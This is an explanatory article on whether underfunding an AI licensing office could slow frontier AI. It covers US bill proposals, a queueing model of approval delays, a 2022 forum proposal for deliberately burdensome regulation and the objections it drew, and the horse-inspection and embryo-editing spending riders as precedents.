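# Deliberately underfunding an AI licensing agency to slow frontier AI

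## How withholding money from a licensing office could delay approvals

Legislators can slow an industry by requiring official approval for an activity and then deliberately leaving the licensing agency without the money or staff to keep up with applications. In artificial intelligence, this strategy would target frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. People who want these models to advance more slowly, usually because they fear catastrophic misuse or a loss of human control, could campaign for a release licence and then oppose, or never request, the budget that would make licences easy to get.

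### Frontier models and licences

A law that regulates frontier models needs a measurable way to distinguish them from other models, and drafters often use the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of its sponsors. Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, proposed a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but only for developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

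A licensing regime is a law that forbids an activity until an official body approves it. For example, a company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that argues for the same kind of regulation for frontier AI, lists preparatory steps that governments should pursue before any frontier model needs approval. If a government deliberately underfunds the licensing agency, the approval requirement takes effect without that preparation.

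Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, now before Congress, would forbid developers to release advanced models without approval. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it a full licensing regime. Some other proposals look similar, but a lack of agency staff would have a quite different effect under them. In one option that Anthropic sketches, a government agency could fine a developer or prohibit its further releases only after finding a specific violation, such as a missing risk report or an independent evaluator who had too little access. Without staff, the agency would find no violations, and releases would continue.

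Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would ban developers from deploying a covered model unless they comply with a Department of Energy evaluation programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Whether an idle programme would block deployment depends on the meaning of "complies". A developer that had handed over everything the department asked for might well be complying, even if the department never tested the model.

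### Where the office's money comes from

A US federal office needs one law that creates it and sets out its powers, and another, called an appropriation, that permits it to draw money from the Treasury. Congress passes most appropriations for a single year at a time. Different committees handle the two kinds of law, so an office can have every power it needs and no budget. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, recommends that Congress make CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, permanent by statute and also fund it.

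Congress often passes its yearly spending bills late. Fiscal 2026 began on 1 October 2025, but Congress was still moving spending bills for it in January 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). When the bills are late, Congress usually passes a stopgap that continues the previous year's spending. This is a problem for a new office, which has no previous year's spending to continue.

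Work left out of a budget can still continue if the parent department is able to pay for it from a general account. An appropriations rider, a clause in a yearly spending law, prevents this by forbidding an agency to spend money on a named task, even if the agency has other funds. A rider normally expires with that law, so its supporters have to get it passed again the following year.

User fees, which applicants pay to fund the review of their applications, have the opposite effect from withholding money. The FDA has used fees from drug companies to hire reviewers since 1992. Frontier developers could easily afford such fees. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal of the same title, counts roughly five such developers. If they split the full cost of an office with a budget of $100 million a year, about what Khan infers from a House draft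 for CAISI, each would pay $20 million. That is 2 per cent of a $1 billion annual budget for AI research and development. Anyone trying to underfund the office would therefore have to keep fees out of the licensing law or persuade Congress to bar the office from spending them.

### No money, too little money, and shortage by accident

A government can give the licensing office no money to process applications, or enough to process only some of them. In the second case, applications arrive faster than the office can process them, so a queue forms. (Even an office with slightly more capacity than it needs will have a queue, as the arithmetic below shows.) Providing no money is much easier to attack politically, because the zero is visible in the budget and an applicant can tell a court or a newspaper that the government requires a licence it has made impossible to obtain. Thin funding looks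 like ordinary thrift, and its effects are harder to trace to anyone's decision.

Agencies can also run short of resources unintentionally, and Khan's account of what a frontier evaluator would need suggests this is likely for AI. Running tests on a finished model is comparatively cheap. The main expenses are classified computing facilities and experts, whom industry pays far more than the government does. Khan points out that special hiring powers would let CAISI recruit faster but would not close the pay gap. CAISI would also have to build several immature functions at once, including model evaluation, standard-setting and certifying private assessors, all of which need the same few specialists.

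Deliberate and accidental funding shortages look the same to an applicant, but legislators respond to them differently once someone notices. Those who wanted the office to work have good reason to add money, let it charge fees or lend it staff, while those who wanted delay have to find reasons to refuse. An accidental backlog therefore shows that a shortage can delay approvals, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could keep a shortage going on purpose.

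### The default rule

Whether a shortage of reviewers delays approvals depends on the law's default rule, which settles what happens when the office does not decide. The discussion so far assumes that applicants must wait, in which case each reviewer the office cannot afford adds to the delay. If the law instead lets them proceed, for instance by treating an application as approved after a deadline, the shortage frees them from review.

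OpenAI's proposal has the second kind of rule. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit them to CAISI for evaluation before public release, and CAISI would have a fixed period to finish. If it ran over because of limited staff, hardware or bandwidth, the developer could release the model without penalty. Even if CAISI finished its evaluation, it could only recommend changes, not block the release, though the developer would have to publish the findings and its own response. Khan observes that such a regime "binds least when capacity is thinnest". An advocate of slower AI who helped to cut CAISI's staff under this law would be removing what little the law did to slow releases.

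Khan suggests either funding CAISI to match the number of evaluations or changing what happens after a missed deadline, perhaps to a time-limited extension. If the law allowed ninety extra days, for example, an office with no staff could hold up each model for at most the original period plus ninety days.

When the requirement begins matters as much. OpenAI proposes making evaluation mandatory only once CAISI has enough expertise and operational capacity. Under a clause like that, an underfunded office never meets the condition, and developers keep releasing models under the existing rules. For underfunding to cause delay, the prohibition has to take effect whether or not the office is ready, and stay in force until the office makes a decision.

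### The arithmetic of the queue

Under a law of that kind, a simple model from queueing theory shows how delay depends on capacity. Suppose applications arrive at random, at an average rate of *a* per year, and a single team reviews them. Review times also vary at random, and the team could finish an average of *c* applications per year if it always had work. Mathematicians call this an M/M/1 queue, where each M stands for a "memoryless" random process and the 1 for the single review team.

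Let *W* be the average time in years from application to decision, and *L* the average number of applications in the office, including the one under review. A new applicant finds *L* applications ahead on average. Each of them takes 1/*c* years, and so does the applicant's own, which gives

*W* = (*L* + 1)/*c*.

A general result known as Little's law supplies the other relation: the average number of applications in the office equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one spends there, or *L* = *aW*. Putting this into the first equation and solving for *W* gives

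*W* = 1/(*c* − *a*).

The formula holds only while *c* is larger than *a*. The figures below are for a hypothetical agency that receives 24 applications a year.

| Review capacity per year | Average time from application to decision | Average number of applications in the office |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 months | 4 |
| 27 | 4 months | 8 |
| 25 | 12 months | 24 |
| 24 | no limit | no limit |
| 20 | no limit | backlog grows by 4 a year |

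Applicants wait even though the office can handle 30 applications a year and receives 24, because applications arrive unevenly. Several arrive in one month and none in the next, and the team cannot use idle weeks to review applications that have not arrived yet. At this capacity, a review takes about twelve days on average, and applicants spend the rest of the two months in line.

The delay depends on the gap between the office's capacity and demand. Cutting capacity by a tenth, from 30 reviews a year to 27, doubles the average time. Losing two more reviews a year then triples that. An appropriator who wanted a moderate delay would find it hard to achieve, because when capacity is close to demand, a small error in forecasting the number of applications changes the average time by months.

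These are long-run averages, though, and an office that opens with no backlog takes time to reach them. After one year, the overloaded office with capacity for 20 applications a year has a backlog of about four, which it can clear in roughly ten weeks. A new applicant would face a year's wait only once the backlog reached twenty, which takes five years at four a year. Thin funding therefore takes years to cause long delays, at least in this model, and five years is a very long time in frontier AI. With no funding at all, *c* is zero and every applicant, including the first, waits until money arrives or the law changes.

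### Where the model fails for frontier AI

The formula suits a large pool of applicants who cannot influence the office or one another. With roughly five frontier developers, 24 applications a year would mean about five from each, and little about them would be random. A developer chooses when to apply, and it may hurry to match a competitor's release, combine several versions of a model in one application or drop a minor version. The law can also change the arrival rate. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a later version of a model needs a new evaluation, and high thresholds would shorten the queue without extra funding. But Khan says the number of assessments could rise as model versions and internal deployments multiply.

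The applicants are also powerful. A company that loses months of sales on a major product has good reason to lobby for a bigger review budget, offer to pay for it, or look for a lawful way around a blocked approval, such as a waiver, a private reviewer or a different official. Hashim and colleagues report that two bills, the MONITOR Act and the current FRONTIER Act, rely on independent verification organisations for testing, while a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, would use government evaluators. If private organisations do most of the review, a shortage of public money slows only the steps left to the government.

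The office need not take applications in order of arrival. In the case with capacity for 27, where the average time is four months, suppose the office always gives priority to eight of the 24 applications but never interrupts a review that has already begun. Those eight then get a decision in about one month on average, and the other sixteen in about five and a half. The overall average is still four months. If the eight come from the leading developers, the frontier hardly slows, and the companies trying to catch up bear nearly all of the delay. The office could instead put the leading developers last, but it seems unlikely to keep doing so for long because they are the most influential applicants.

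Finally, capacity depends on how thorough the reviews are. The office that can finish 20 a year spends about eighteen days on each. If its managers cut that to twelve, it can finish 30, and the endless backlog shrinks to an average wait of two months with the same staff and budget. Managers under pressure will be tempted to do this. Approvals would then be faster but based on weaker checks, which is close to the worst outcome for someone who wanted delay because the models are dangerous.

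### Who would have to cooperate

For underfunding to delay approvals, the licensing law would need an unusual combination of features: a prohibition that starts before the office is ready, a default rule that makes applicants wait, no user fees that the office can spend freely, and no easy way to bypass the office. Many of the legislators most willing to vote for licensing would presumably do so because they want the models examined, and they would notice if that didn't happen.

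Appropriators, the members of Congress who draft the spending laws, would have to underfund the office year after year. This is easier at first, because a new office gets no money until Congress approves funding. It becomes harder once a backlog has formed and applicants have sent lobbyists, and any rider, a provision attached to a spending bill, needs a new majority each time.

Because the executive branch spends the money and runs the office, its officials might leave the office understaffed even when Congress has funded it, or they might supplement a small budget with staff and equipment from elsewhere. OpenAI proposes that the White House coordinate support for CAISI from across the government, with national security agencies supplying people and data. Unless Congress forbade such help, an administration that wanted models released could get many of them reviewed on a very small appropriation.

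Advocates of slowing AI development do not control any of these three groups. They can lobby for a licence requirement, but other people decide whether there is a working office to issue the licences, and those people can change their minds every year.

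## An early forum proposal to slow AI with burdensome rules

Advocates who cannot control a licensing office's budget might still slow developers by lobbying for an approval process so burdensome that it causes delays even when the office is fully staffed. A user writing under the name of the agronomist Norman Borlaug proposed something like this in 2022 in *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk. Another user quoted the post at length on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, and LessWrong readers discussed it again in 2023.

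### The plan

Borlaug thought AI companies were likely to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people, before anyone knew how to control it, and feared that this would lead to human extinction. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus then expected AGI in about thirteen years. Nearly everyone who shared the fear was working on alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and Borlaug knew of nobody trying to slow the companies down.

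Under the heading "Slow down AI with stupid regulations", the post recommends lobbying for a government committee on "AI bias and public welfare". Developers would need the committee's approval to deploy any new model, under a definition broad enough to cover nearly everything at the state of the art. Borlaug compares this to certifying medical-record software as compliant with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. The comparison is loose, since the US health department does not certify software under that law.

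A publicity campaign would build support for the committee. Campaigners would talk about racist algorithms and lost jobs, put a bereaved family on television to describe a man who turned to fentanyl after losing his job to AI, and find people harmed by AI to testify before legislators. Think tanks would write papers for congressional staff, stressing harm to the groups each member of Congress already cared about. Universities would make researchers show that a system was harmless before publishing a paper on it, and would add requirements after every embarrassment. Borlaug also wanted to recruit effective altruists from China, ideally with senior Communist Party connections, to start a similar effort there.

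The plan did not require the committee to consider extinction. Discrimination and job loss are real harms that campaigners could have described truthfully, but Borlaug chose them because they were concrete and legislators already cared about them. The time developers and academics spent getting approval would cause the delay, whatever the reviewers concluded about bias.

Borlaug cited restrictive zoning in American cities, defence contracts that guarantee a percentage profit on top of costs, and Germany's closure of its nuclear power plants as evidence that bad rules can stop an industry. Only zoning works by making people wait for permission. The contracts gave suppliers less reason to economise, and Germany banned nuclear power outright. One commenter thought the German case might even count against the plan, because Germany burned coal instead, which the commenter considered more dangerous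 in a less visible way. Rules aimed at released models could similarly push developers towards models they use only internally.

Another LessWrong writer proposed an "FDA for Artificial Intelligence" in the same year and was more open about wanting bad law. They hoped for vague wording, arbitrary powers for officials, and provisions to please every faction, such as a ban on AI that discriminates against non-binary people and a ban on AI that promotes non-binary identities, ideally in the same bill. The writer responded to the objection that compliance staff could not tell dangerous research from harmless research by saying that the staff would block both.

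### Objections from other forum users

Several people who shared Borlaug's fear of AGI thought the plan would hurt their own side. One warned that once AI became a partisan issue, alignment researchers would be tempting targets for the new rules. The same commenter expected established companies to make a show of safety while helping to write the regulations, and new alignment organisations to struggle to start. This commenter accepted ruthless politics, and even thought that officials who understood the danger might have to lie about their motives, but objected that Borlaug's allies would not be in charge. Another user worried that the public would come to see AI safety as a left-wing cause and reject it in a backlash. A third suggested a separate campaign for conservatives and offered a sample speech about Silicon Valley elites, but admitted that each party tends to embrace whatever the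 other attacks.

The FDA proposal drew a more specific version of this objection, which was that DeepMind, Google's AI company, could easily pay for compliance, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small alignment non-profit, might find its work illegal. An exemption for alignment research might not help if courts read it narrowly. A defender replied that regulators usually step in where a product could harm its users, and the institute sold no products. That answer is fairly strong for theoretical work, but weaker for researchers who need to train or test large models. Another defender agreed that big companies would probably capture the agency but saw this as an advantage, because a few protected firms might agree on safety more easily than many competitors. If so, the rules would help by reducing competition, even if the leading firms kept moving quickly.

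Foreign competition came up repeatedly as an objection. Researchers could move to countries that welcomed them, and if China was catching up, a frightened Congress might repeal the restrictions and subsidise a race. On the EA Forum, one user added that the most responsible companies would probably comply most fully and so lose ground to the others. Borlaug expected other governments to copy American rules, as they had copied one another during the COVID pandemic. When commenters on the FDA proposal discussed a similar claim, one said that the United States had not copied Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, and another pointed out that California had passed a weaker version. Such copying takes years and is often partial, which is a problem if the aim is to hold back every leading developer at once.

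A commenter who returned to the post in 2023 thought it wrongly assumed that society would not regulate AI unless activists tricked it into doing so. The commenter argued that most people are not keen on having AI upend their lives, and that they would see it coming because it would improve over years and in public. Governments could also act fairly easily, since progress depended on large computing centres and a handful of chip makers. If regulation was coming anyway, the useful work was to make it good, and a push for any rules could lock in bad ones that later reformers would struggle to replace. The argument is persuasive about the demand for regulation, and the licensing bills now before Congress support it. But it does not show that good rules would arrive in time, which matters because Borlaug wanted to gain time.

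Others objected to the deception because a group known for supporting laws on false grounds would lose the public's trust and give its opponents an excuse to use the same tactic. One sympathetic reader suggested a compromise in which campaigners who sincerely cared about bias and unemployment would talk about those problems, without claiming they were the only ones, and play down extinction. This would avoid outright lies but still mislead legislators about what the campaigners most wanted.

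### Silence among experts, and the value of delay

The commenter who warned about partisan politics had also said that "much smarter people" usually dismissed such ideas, and took this as a strong signal against them. Another user disagreed, having asked a safety researcher at a major AI company about the view that speeding up AI was wrong. The researcher seemed frightened and said it was hard to think about because it might cause conflict with colleagues. Someone else well versed in AI safety had said privately that it would probably help if the public tried to slow AI or talked about it as frightening, but that doing so personally seemed disadvantageous for altruistic reasons. Experts might therefore keep quiet because of where they worked, and newcomers might mistake their silence for a judgement on the ideas' merits.

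Two private conversations are weak evidence, and the user who reported them was unsure of the explanation. The first commenter replied that people in AI policy had explained their reasons in conversation, so the signal had never been their silence. The user was also defending legal efforts to slow AI in general, such as saying openly that the race was antisocial. Experts might be too timid about such efforts and still be right to reject a sham committee on bias.

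Some people in the field opposed any delay, because humanity might destroy itself in another way while it waited. A commenter worked out how large that other danger would have to be. Suppose AGI in 2030 would leave a 40 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, and AGI in 2050 would leave 50 per cent if nothing else went wrong first. If *p* is the chance of some other existential disaster in the intervening twenty years, the two dates are equally good when

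0.5 × (1 − *p*) = 0.4,

so *p* is 0.2, or roughly 10 per cent a decade. The commenter knew of no danger outside AI that was close to that. The answer depends heavily on how much safer the extra years make AGI, though. If they raise the chance of survival only from 40 to 42 per cent, a 5 per cent risk of another disaster is enough to cancel the benefit. Rules that tied up alignment researchers along with everyone else would push the gain towards the lower figure.

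Borlaug backed away from the plan in a comment about a year after the post, admitting to having been emotional about the lack of effort and not having thought carefully enough. Borlaug now favored requiring new systems to pass safety tests and to be reasonably interpretable, meaning that people can work out how they reach their outputs. If enough people could be convinced of the danger, Borlaug also wanted governments to cap the computing power used in training and lower the cap over time to offset improvements in algorithms. Campaigners could argue for all of this openly. A shortage of staff would weaken such a cap, since developers would not need approval to train below the limit.

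### Grace's case for slowing AI openly

In December 2022, the same year as Borlaug's post, the research group AI Impacts published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). Grace openly argued that people who feared extinction should consider slowing AI and should say that this was their aim. Her suggestions included persuading researchers and funders to stop, warning the public that AI could become seriously dangerous, agreeing in advance when laboratories would pause, and restricting the supply of computing power.

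Grace agreed with Borlaug that clumsy regulation slows things down. Under the heading "Obstruction doesn't need discernment", she argued that officials need to understand a technology to speed up a particular part of it, but can slow down a broad field without that understanding. She was responding to people who thought regulators knew too little to be useful, and she did not suggest misleading anyone.

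She also doubted that the public was hard to convince. Drivers, a make-up artist and her own therapist had followed the argument about extinction without much trouble, and surveys seemed to show substantial though not overwhelming concern. Casual conversations are a poor sample, because people are often polite to a passenger or a customer. But if she was even roughly right, advocates who campaigned about bias would risk their reputation to hide a reason that many people would have accepted.

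Her answer to the worry about foreign competition uses a simple game. Two sides each hold ten units of wealth. Building powerful AI costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes everything the other has. If anyone builds, there is also a 50 per cent chance that both sides lose all ten units. The average results for one side are:

| | The other side holds back | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
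| This side holds back | 0 | −10 |
| This side builds | −1 | −6 |

Each side does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint is stable if both expect it. But with these payoffs, if the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent, building is the better choice whatever the rival does. The median machine-learning researcher in the survey Grace cites put the risk of extinction at 5 to 10 per cent. Grace stressed that the numbers in her example were invented and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building. If that loss is 190 units, restraint becomes the best response to a restrained rival once the risk passes 4.5 per cent.

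As Grace noted, this kind of restraint works best when the two sides talk. A government that slowed its companies through a committee on bias would not be telling its rivals about the risk of extinction, so they would have little reason to hold back in return.

### Nobody has publicly proposed withholding the money

Under Borlaug's plan, as with an underfunded licensing office, developers would need permission to deploy, and supporters would value the delay more than the review. But the post does not discuss the committee's budget, and a committee that kept adding requirements would need plenty of staff. In the queueing model above, long procedures and staff cuts both reduce the number of applications an office can finish in a year, but they burden applicants differently. A rich developer can hire people to complete paperwork, but it cannot hire more government reviewers unless the law lets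 it pay for them. Congress would also have little control over the academic part of the plan, because universities generally run their own review boards.

Forum users sometimes discussed cutting funding, but they meant funding for research. One listed fusion power and space exploration as technologies that governments had slowed by defunding, and another replied that this would be hard with AI. Private companies pay for most frontier development, so Congress cannot stop it by cutting a research budget.

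No organisation is known to have publicly proposed creating an AI licensing office and then withholding the money it needs to grant licences. Published suggestions tend to favour supporting regulators instead. One user in the EA Forum discussion *Slowing down AI progress?* recommended supporting national laws and agencies that regulate advanced AI, along with investigative journalism and campaigns for treaties. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock call for strong regulatory institutions that can respond quickly to unforeseen dangers, and expect the cost to fall on taxpayers, with only negligible burdens on AI companies. These sources are better evidence of public positions than of private ones, since anyone who hoped to underfund an office quietly would have good reason not to publish the plan.

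## Horse inspection and embryo editing, two approvals Congress stopped funding

Congress has openly cut off the money for two kinds of approval. Since fiscal 2006, with one gap, it has barred the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) from spending money on inspecting horses for slaughter. Since fiscal 2016, it has barred the FDA from even acknowledging an application for a clinical trial that uses genetically modified human embryos. Congress had passed the approval requirements decades earlier for ordinary safety reasons. The USDA kept inspecting cattle, and the FDA kept reviewing other drugs. It is probably easier to cut off funding for one kind of approval at a working agency than to create a new agency and underfund all of it.

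### The horse-inspection rider

Under the Federal Meat Inspection Act, a plant may not slaughter horses for human food until federal inspectors have examined the animals, so a ban on paying inspectors amounts to a ban on slaughter. In 2005 the United States had three such plants, two in Texas and one in DeKalb, Illinois. All three had foreign owners and sold horse meat mainly for people abroad to eat.

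According to *Horse Welfare* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, members introduced bills to ban horse slaughter in two successive Congresses, but none passed. In 2005 they instead proposed an amendment to the yearly agriculture spending bill. The amendment passed the House by 269 votes to 158 and the Senate by 69 to 28. The president signed the bill on 10 November, and 120 days later USDA could no longer pay anyone to inspect horses, either at the plants or on the way to them.

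In the House debate, both sides argued about whether to end horse slaughter rather than about the cost of inspectors, and the amendment's supporters were fairly open about their aim. According to GAO's summary, opponents argued that slaughter would move across the borders and that horses would suffer on the longer journeys. Supporters replied that there was no evidence of worse welfare in states that had already banned slaughter.

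### USDA lets the plants pay

Thirteen days after the president signed the law, the three plants petitioned USDA to let them pay for inspections themselves. The department agreed, saying the plants would otherwise presumably go out of business. Its fee programme began on 10 March 2006, the day the spending ban took effect, so inspections could continue without a break. The ban did not visibly reduce slaughter in its first year. The plants slaughtered 104,899 horses in 2006, up from 94,037 in 2005 and the most since 1996.

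The Humane Society and other groups sued, arguing among other things that the fee programme violated the rider. In *The Humane Society of the United States v. Mike Johanns* (2006), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to block the programme. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly held that the rider on its face "effectuates only a change in federal funding" and did not protect the environmental and other interests the groups had raised, so they had no standing to enforce it. This is a general weakness of spending bans, because the people who campaigned for one may be unable to sue an agency that gets round it.

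The groups won a year later on a different argument. Federal agencies must consider the environmental effects of major actions before they take them, and USDA had set up the fee programme without an environmental review. In *Humane Soc. of US v. Johanns*, Kollar-Kotelly (2007) struck down the programme for that reason and ordered USDA not to run it. She did not rule that the rider prohibited fees, so USDA could in principle have done the review and tried again.

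By then Congress was funding the government through stopgap spending laws, which kept the rider in force. Animal People's *Judge says horse slaughter violates National Environmental Policy Act* (2007) quotes a Humane Society statement that the rider would last until 30 September 2007. In fiscal 2008 Congress renewed the rider and also barred USDA from spending on the fee programme.

The wider ban closed other routes too. A 2008 farm law allowed small plants with state inspectors to sell meat across state lines, but it required the federal government to repay states at least 60 per cent of inspection costs. USDA could not make those payments for horses, so it left horse meat out of the scheme. Officials told GAO that the same problem would stop slaughterhouses run by Native American tribes from selling across state lines or abroad.

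### State laws closed the last plants

By the time Congress barred the fee programme, all three plants had closed because of state law. Texas had banned the sale or possession of horse meat in 1949, and in January 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that the ban applied to the two plants there. They stopped processing horses for export as human food after that ruling, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *Horse inspections for a fee not allowed, court says* (2007), but GAO dates the end of their operations to May. When Kollar-Kotelly ruled against the fee programme in March, the DeKalb plant was the only one still fully working. Illinois banned horse slaughter in May, an appeals court upheld the ban in September, and the DeKalb plant closed that month.

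The plants would therefore probably have closed in 2007 even without the rider. After that, the rider stopped anyone from opening a plant in a state that allowed it, though there was some demand for new plants. Arkansas, Oklahoma, Utah and Wyoming passed resolutions urging Congress to help slaughter resume, and Montana changed its law to make a plant harder to block in court.

The rider lapsed for about two years, which gives a rough test of how much it mattered. Congress left it out of the fiscal 2012 spending law in November 2011, five months after GAO had suggested reconsidering it, and restored it in January 2014. In between, businesses filed at least six applications for horse inspection, and in June 2013 USDA approved a plant in Roswell, New Mexico. Animal welfare groups sued again over the lack of an environmental review, and a judge halted inspections in August while she considered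 the case, but this time the groups lost. Food Safety News' *Judge's Ruling Favors USDA Providing Horse Slaughter Inspections* (2013) reported that Judge Christina Armijo decided the department did not need a review before it granted inspections. New Mexico's attorney general then obtained a state court order against the plant, and the rider returned before any plant had slaughtered a horse.

The applications suggest that the rider had held some businesses back. But for more than two years after it lapsed, lawsuits, a state official and the time needed for approval kept the plants shut. The rider's history may also have discouraged investors during that time, since a plant takes money to build and Congress could end its inspections in any year's spending law.

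### Where the horses went

American horses went on going to slaughter, in Canada and Mexico. The table uses GAO's figures, with the two kinds of slaughter added together.

| Year | Slaughtered in the US | Exported for slaughter | Total | Exported for other purposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 66,183 | 23,782 | 89,965 | 32,632 |
| 2005 | 94,037 | 25,145 | 119,182 | 36,078 |
| 2006 | 104,899 | 32,789 | 137,688 | 18,846 |
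| 2007 | 29,767 | 78,061 | 107,828 | 21,111 |
| 2008 | 0 | 99,049 | 99,049 | 55,077 |
| 2009 | 0 | 109,487 | 109,487 | 39,340 |
| 2010 | 0 | 137,984 | 137,984 | 30,027 |

Between 2006 and 2010, exports for slaughter rose by 148 per cent to Canada and by 660 per cent to Mexico. GAO stressed that the total number of US horses slaughtered at home and abroad was almost the same in 2010 as in 2006. The years between look better for the campaigners, and the 2008 total was 28 per cent below the 2006 level. Some of that fall may only reflect how exporters described their horses. Exports for other purposes rose by about 34,000 in 2008, and USDA officials thought some of these were "feeder" horses, which foreign feedlots fattened before sending them to slaughter. The export figures are also unofficial estimates, which USDA compiled from Canadian and Mexican records.

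Even if the whole dip was real, it lasted only about three years. Slaughterhouses in Canada and Mexico already had customers in Europe and Asia, so American dealers mainly needed to drive the horses farther.

### What GAO concluded about welfare

GAO concluded that horse welfare in the United States had generally declined since 2007, by an unknown amount. The chief veterinary officials of all 17 states it consulted reported a decline, which they most often blamed on the recession and the end of domestic slaughter, but few had data. Investigations of neglect and abuse rose in Colorado from about 1,000 in 2005 to 1,588 in 2009, and in Indiana from 20 in 2006 to 55 in 2009.

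The recession began in December 2007, three months after the last plant closed, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. GAO tried to do so using the prices of about 12,000 horses at three auctions, with regional unemployment to account for the recession. It estimated that the end of slaughter had cut prices by 21 per cent for the cheapest horses and 8 per cent for mid-priced ones, with no significant effect on expensive ones. This makes sense because dealers buying for slaughter want cheap horses. An owner who can't sell a horse may be more likely to neglect or abandon it. The estimate covers the end of slaughter as a whole and does not isolate the rider's effect.

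Animal welfare groups disputed the link with neglect. The Humane Society reported no documented rise in cases in California after the state banned the trade in 1998, and the Animal Welfare Institute had offered $1,000 for tips about abandoned horses there but received none. Both the unclaimed reward and the officials' anecdotes are rather weak evidence.

GAO had stronger evidence that horses were travelling farther to slaughter. It estimated from a sample of about 400 shipping certificates that horses travelled an average of 753 miles after their owners had designated them for slaughter, up from 550 before the plants closed. The true distances were probably longer, because some owners did the paperwork only near the border or the plant. American rules on humane transport and slaughter no longer protected the horses once they had left the country.

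The rider also hampered inspectors inside the United States. In 2010 USDA's only compliance officer for horse transport found that a mare had given birth in a trailer, a possible breach of the rule against shipping mares likely to foal on the way. The officer could inspect the trailer and the paperwork, but could not spend public money examining the horses to identify the mother. The rider's supporters had hoped to spare horses from slaughter, but it made the horses still being shipped to slaughter harder to protect. GAO suggested that Congress either reconsider the rider or openly ban both slaughter and exports for slaughter.

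Congress has done neither permanently. Western Livestock Journal's *Bill urges permanent horse slaughter export ban* (2026) reported that in July 2026 lawmakers were still seeking a ban on exporting horses for slaughter. By then the government had suspended live horse exports to Mexico, but only to control screwworm, a parasite.

### The embryo rider

The other spending ban covers changes to human embryos that would pass to later generations. A developer must submit an application to the FDA before testing a new drug or biological product on people. The agency applies this rule to modified embryos when a doctor intends to start a pregnancy with one. Section 734 of the agriculture and FDA spending law, which Congress (2026) last amended in February, bars the FDA from spending money to tell an applicant that it has received such an application.

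A developer may normally begin a drug trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. If Congress had only stopped the FDA from spending money to review embryo editing applications, the trials could therefore have gone ahead. The drafters added a second sentence, under which the law treats the application as never received and the trial may not begin. That sentence is an ordinary prohibition placed in a spending law. Congress did not need one in the horse inspection rider, because a slaughterhouse already had to wait for an inspector.

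Scientists can still edit embryos in the laboratory without the FDA's permission if they do not try to start a pregnancy. They need private money for this work, because another rider forbids federal funding of research that destroys embryos.

Members of the House Appropriations Committee added the clause to the agriculture bill in mid-2015, a few months after Chinese scientists published the first attempt to edit human embryos. In its report on the bill, the committee argued that researchers did not yet understand the possible side effects and that editing raised serious ethical questions. Congress hardly debated the clause, which became law that December in a spending act of about 2,000 pages. The horse amendment, by contrast, had won separate votes in both chambers. The sponsors' aim was clear from the text of the embryo clause, but few members had much reason to read it.

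In May 2019 a House subcommittee, by then under Democratic control, left the clause out of its spending bill. Only six months earlier, He Jiankui, a scientist in China, had announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited, and researchers around the world had condemned him. The full committee put the clause back within weeks. Members discussed whether to exempt a treatment for inherited mitochondrial disease, which the clause also blocked, but they did not add an exception.

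### Whether the two riders are still in force

Both riders remain in force as of early December 2026. The fiscal 2026 law contains the embryo clause and the ban on horse inspections, including inspections for a fee. That law ran until 30 September, but Congress had not finished the next year's spending bills by then. A stopgap extended current spending until 11 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*. Stopgaps normally carry over riders. The one in Congress' *Public Law 119-37* (2025), for example, continued programmes "under the authority and conditions" of the previous year's laws. On 4 December, KXEL's *Congress faces renewed pressure to advance farm bill before funding deadline* (2026) reported that Congress was still negotiating.

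The House has already passed a fiscal 2027 bill that includes the embryo clause. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026), lawyers who specialise in FDA matters, call the clause notable in their blog post *Riders on the Storm Part 1* and suggest it may be a step towards tighter limits. They do not mention that it was already law, under the same section number. If even specialists can write about the clause as though it were new, such a rider can evidently last a long time without attracting much attention.

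### Mitochondrial replacement at home and abroad

The embryo rider has most clearly harmed families with mitochondrial disease. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, have a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal illness. In mitochondrial replacement, doctors remove the main set of genes from a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria and replace it with the mother's. They can do this before or after fertilisation.

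The change is heritable because a daughter born this way could pass the donor's mitochondria to her children, though a son would not. In February 2016 an expert committee commissioned by the FDA concluded that trials could be ethical if they began with male embryos only. But the rider had become law less than two months earlier, and the FDA announced that it could not consider such trials and has not made an exception for male embryos.

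John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, found a way round this. He treated a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a mitochondrial disease of the nervous system. His team did the replacement in New York and transferred the embryo to the mother's womb in Mexico, which had no specific rules against it. She gave birth to a boy in April 2016. The following year the FDA warned Zhang to stop marketing the procedure in the United States and reminded him that exporting such embryos was restricted.

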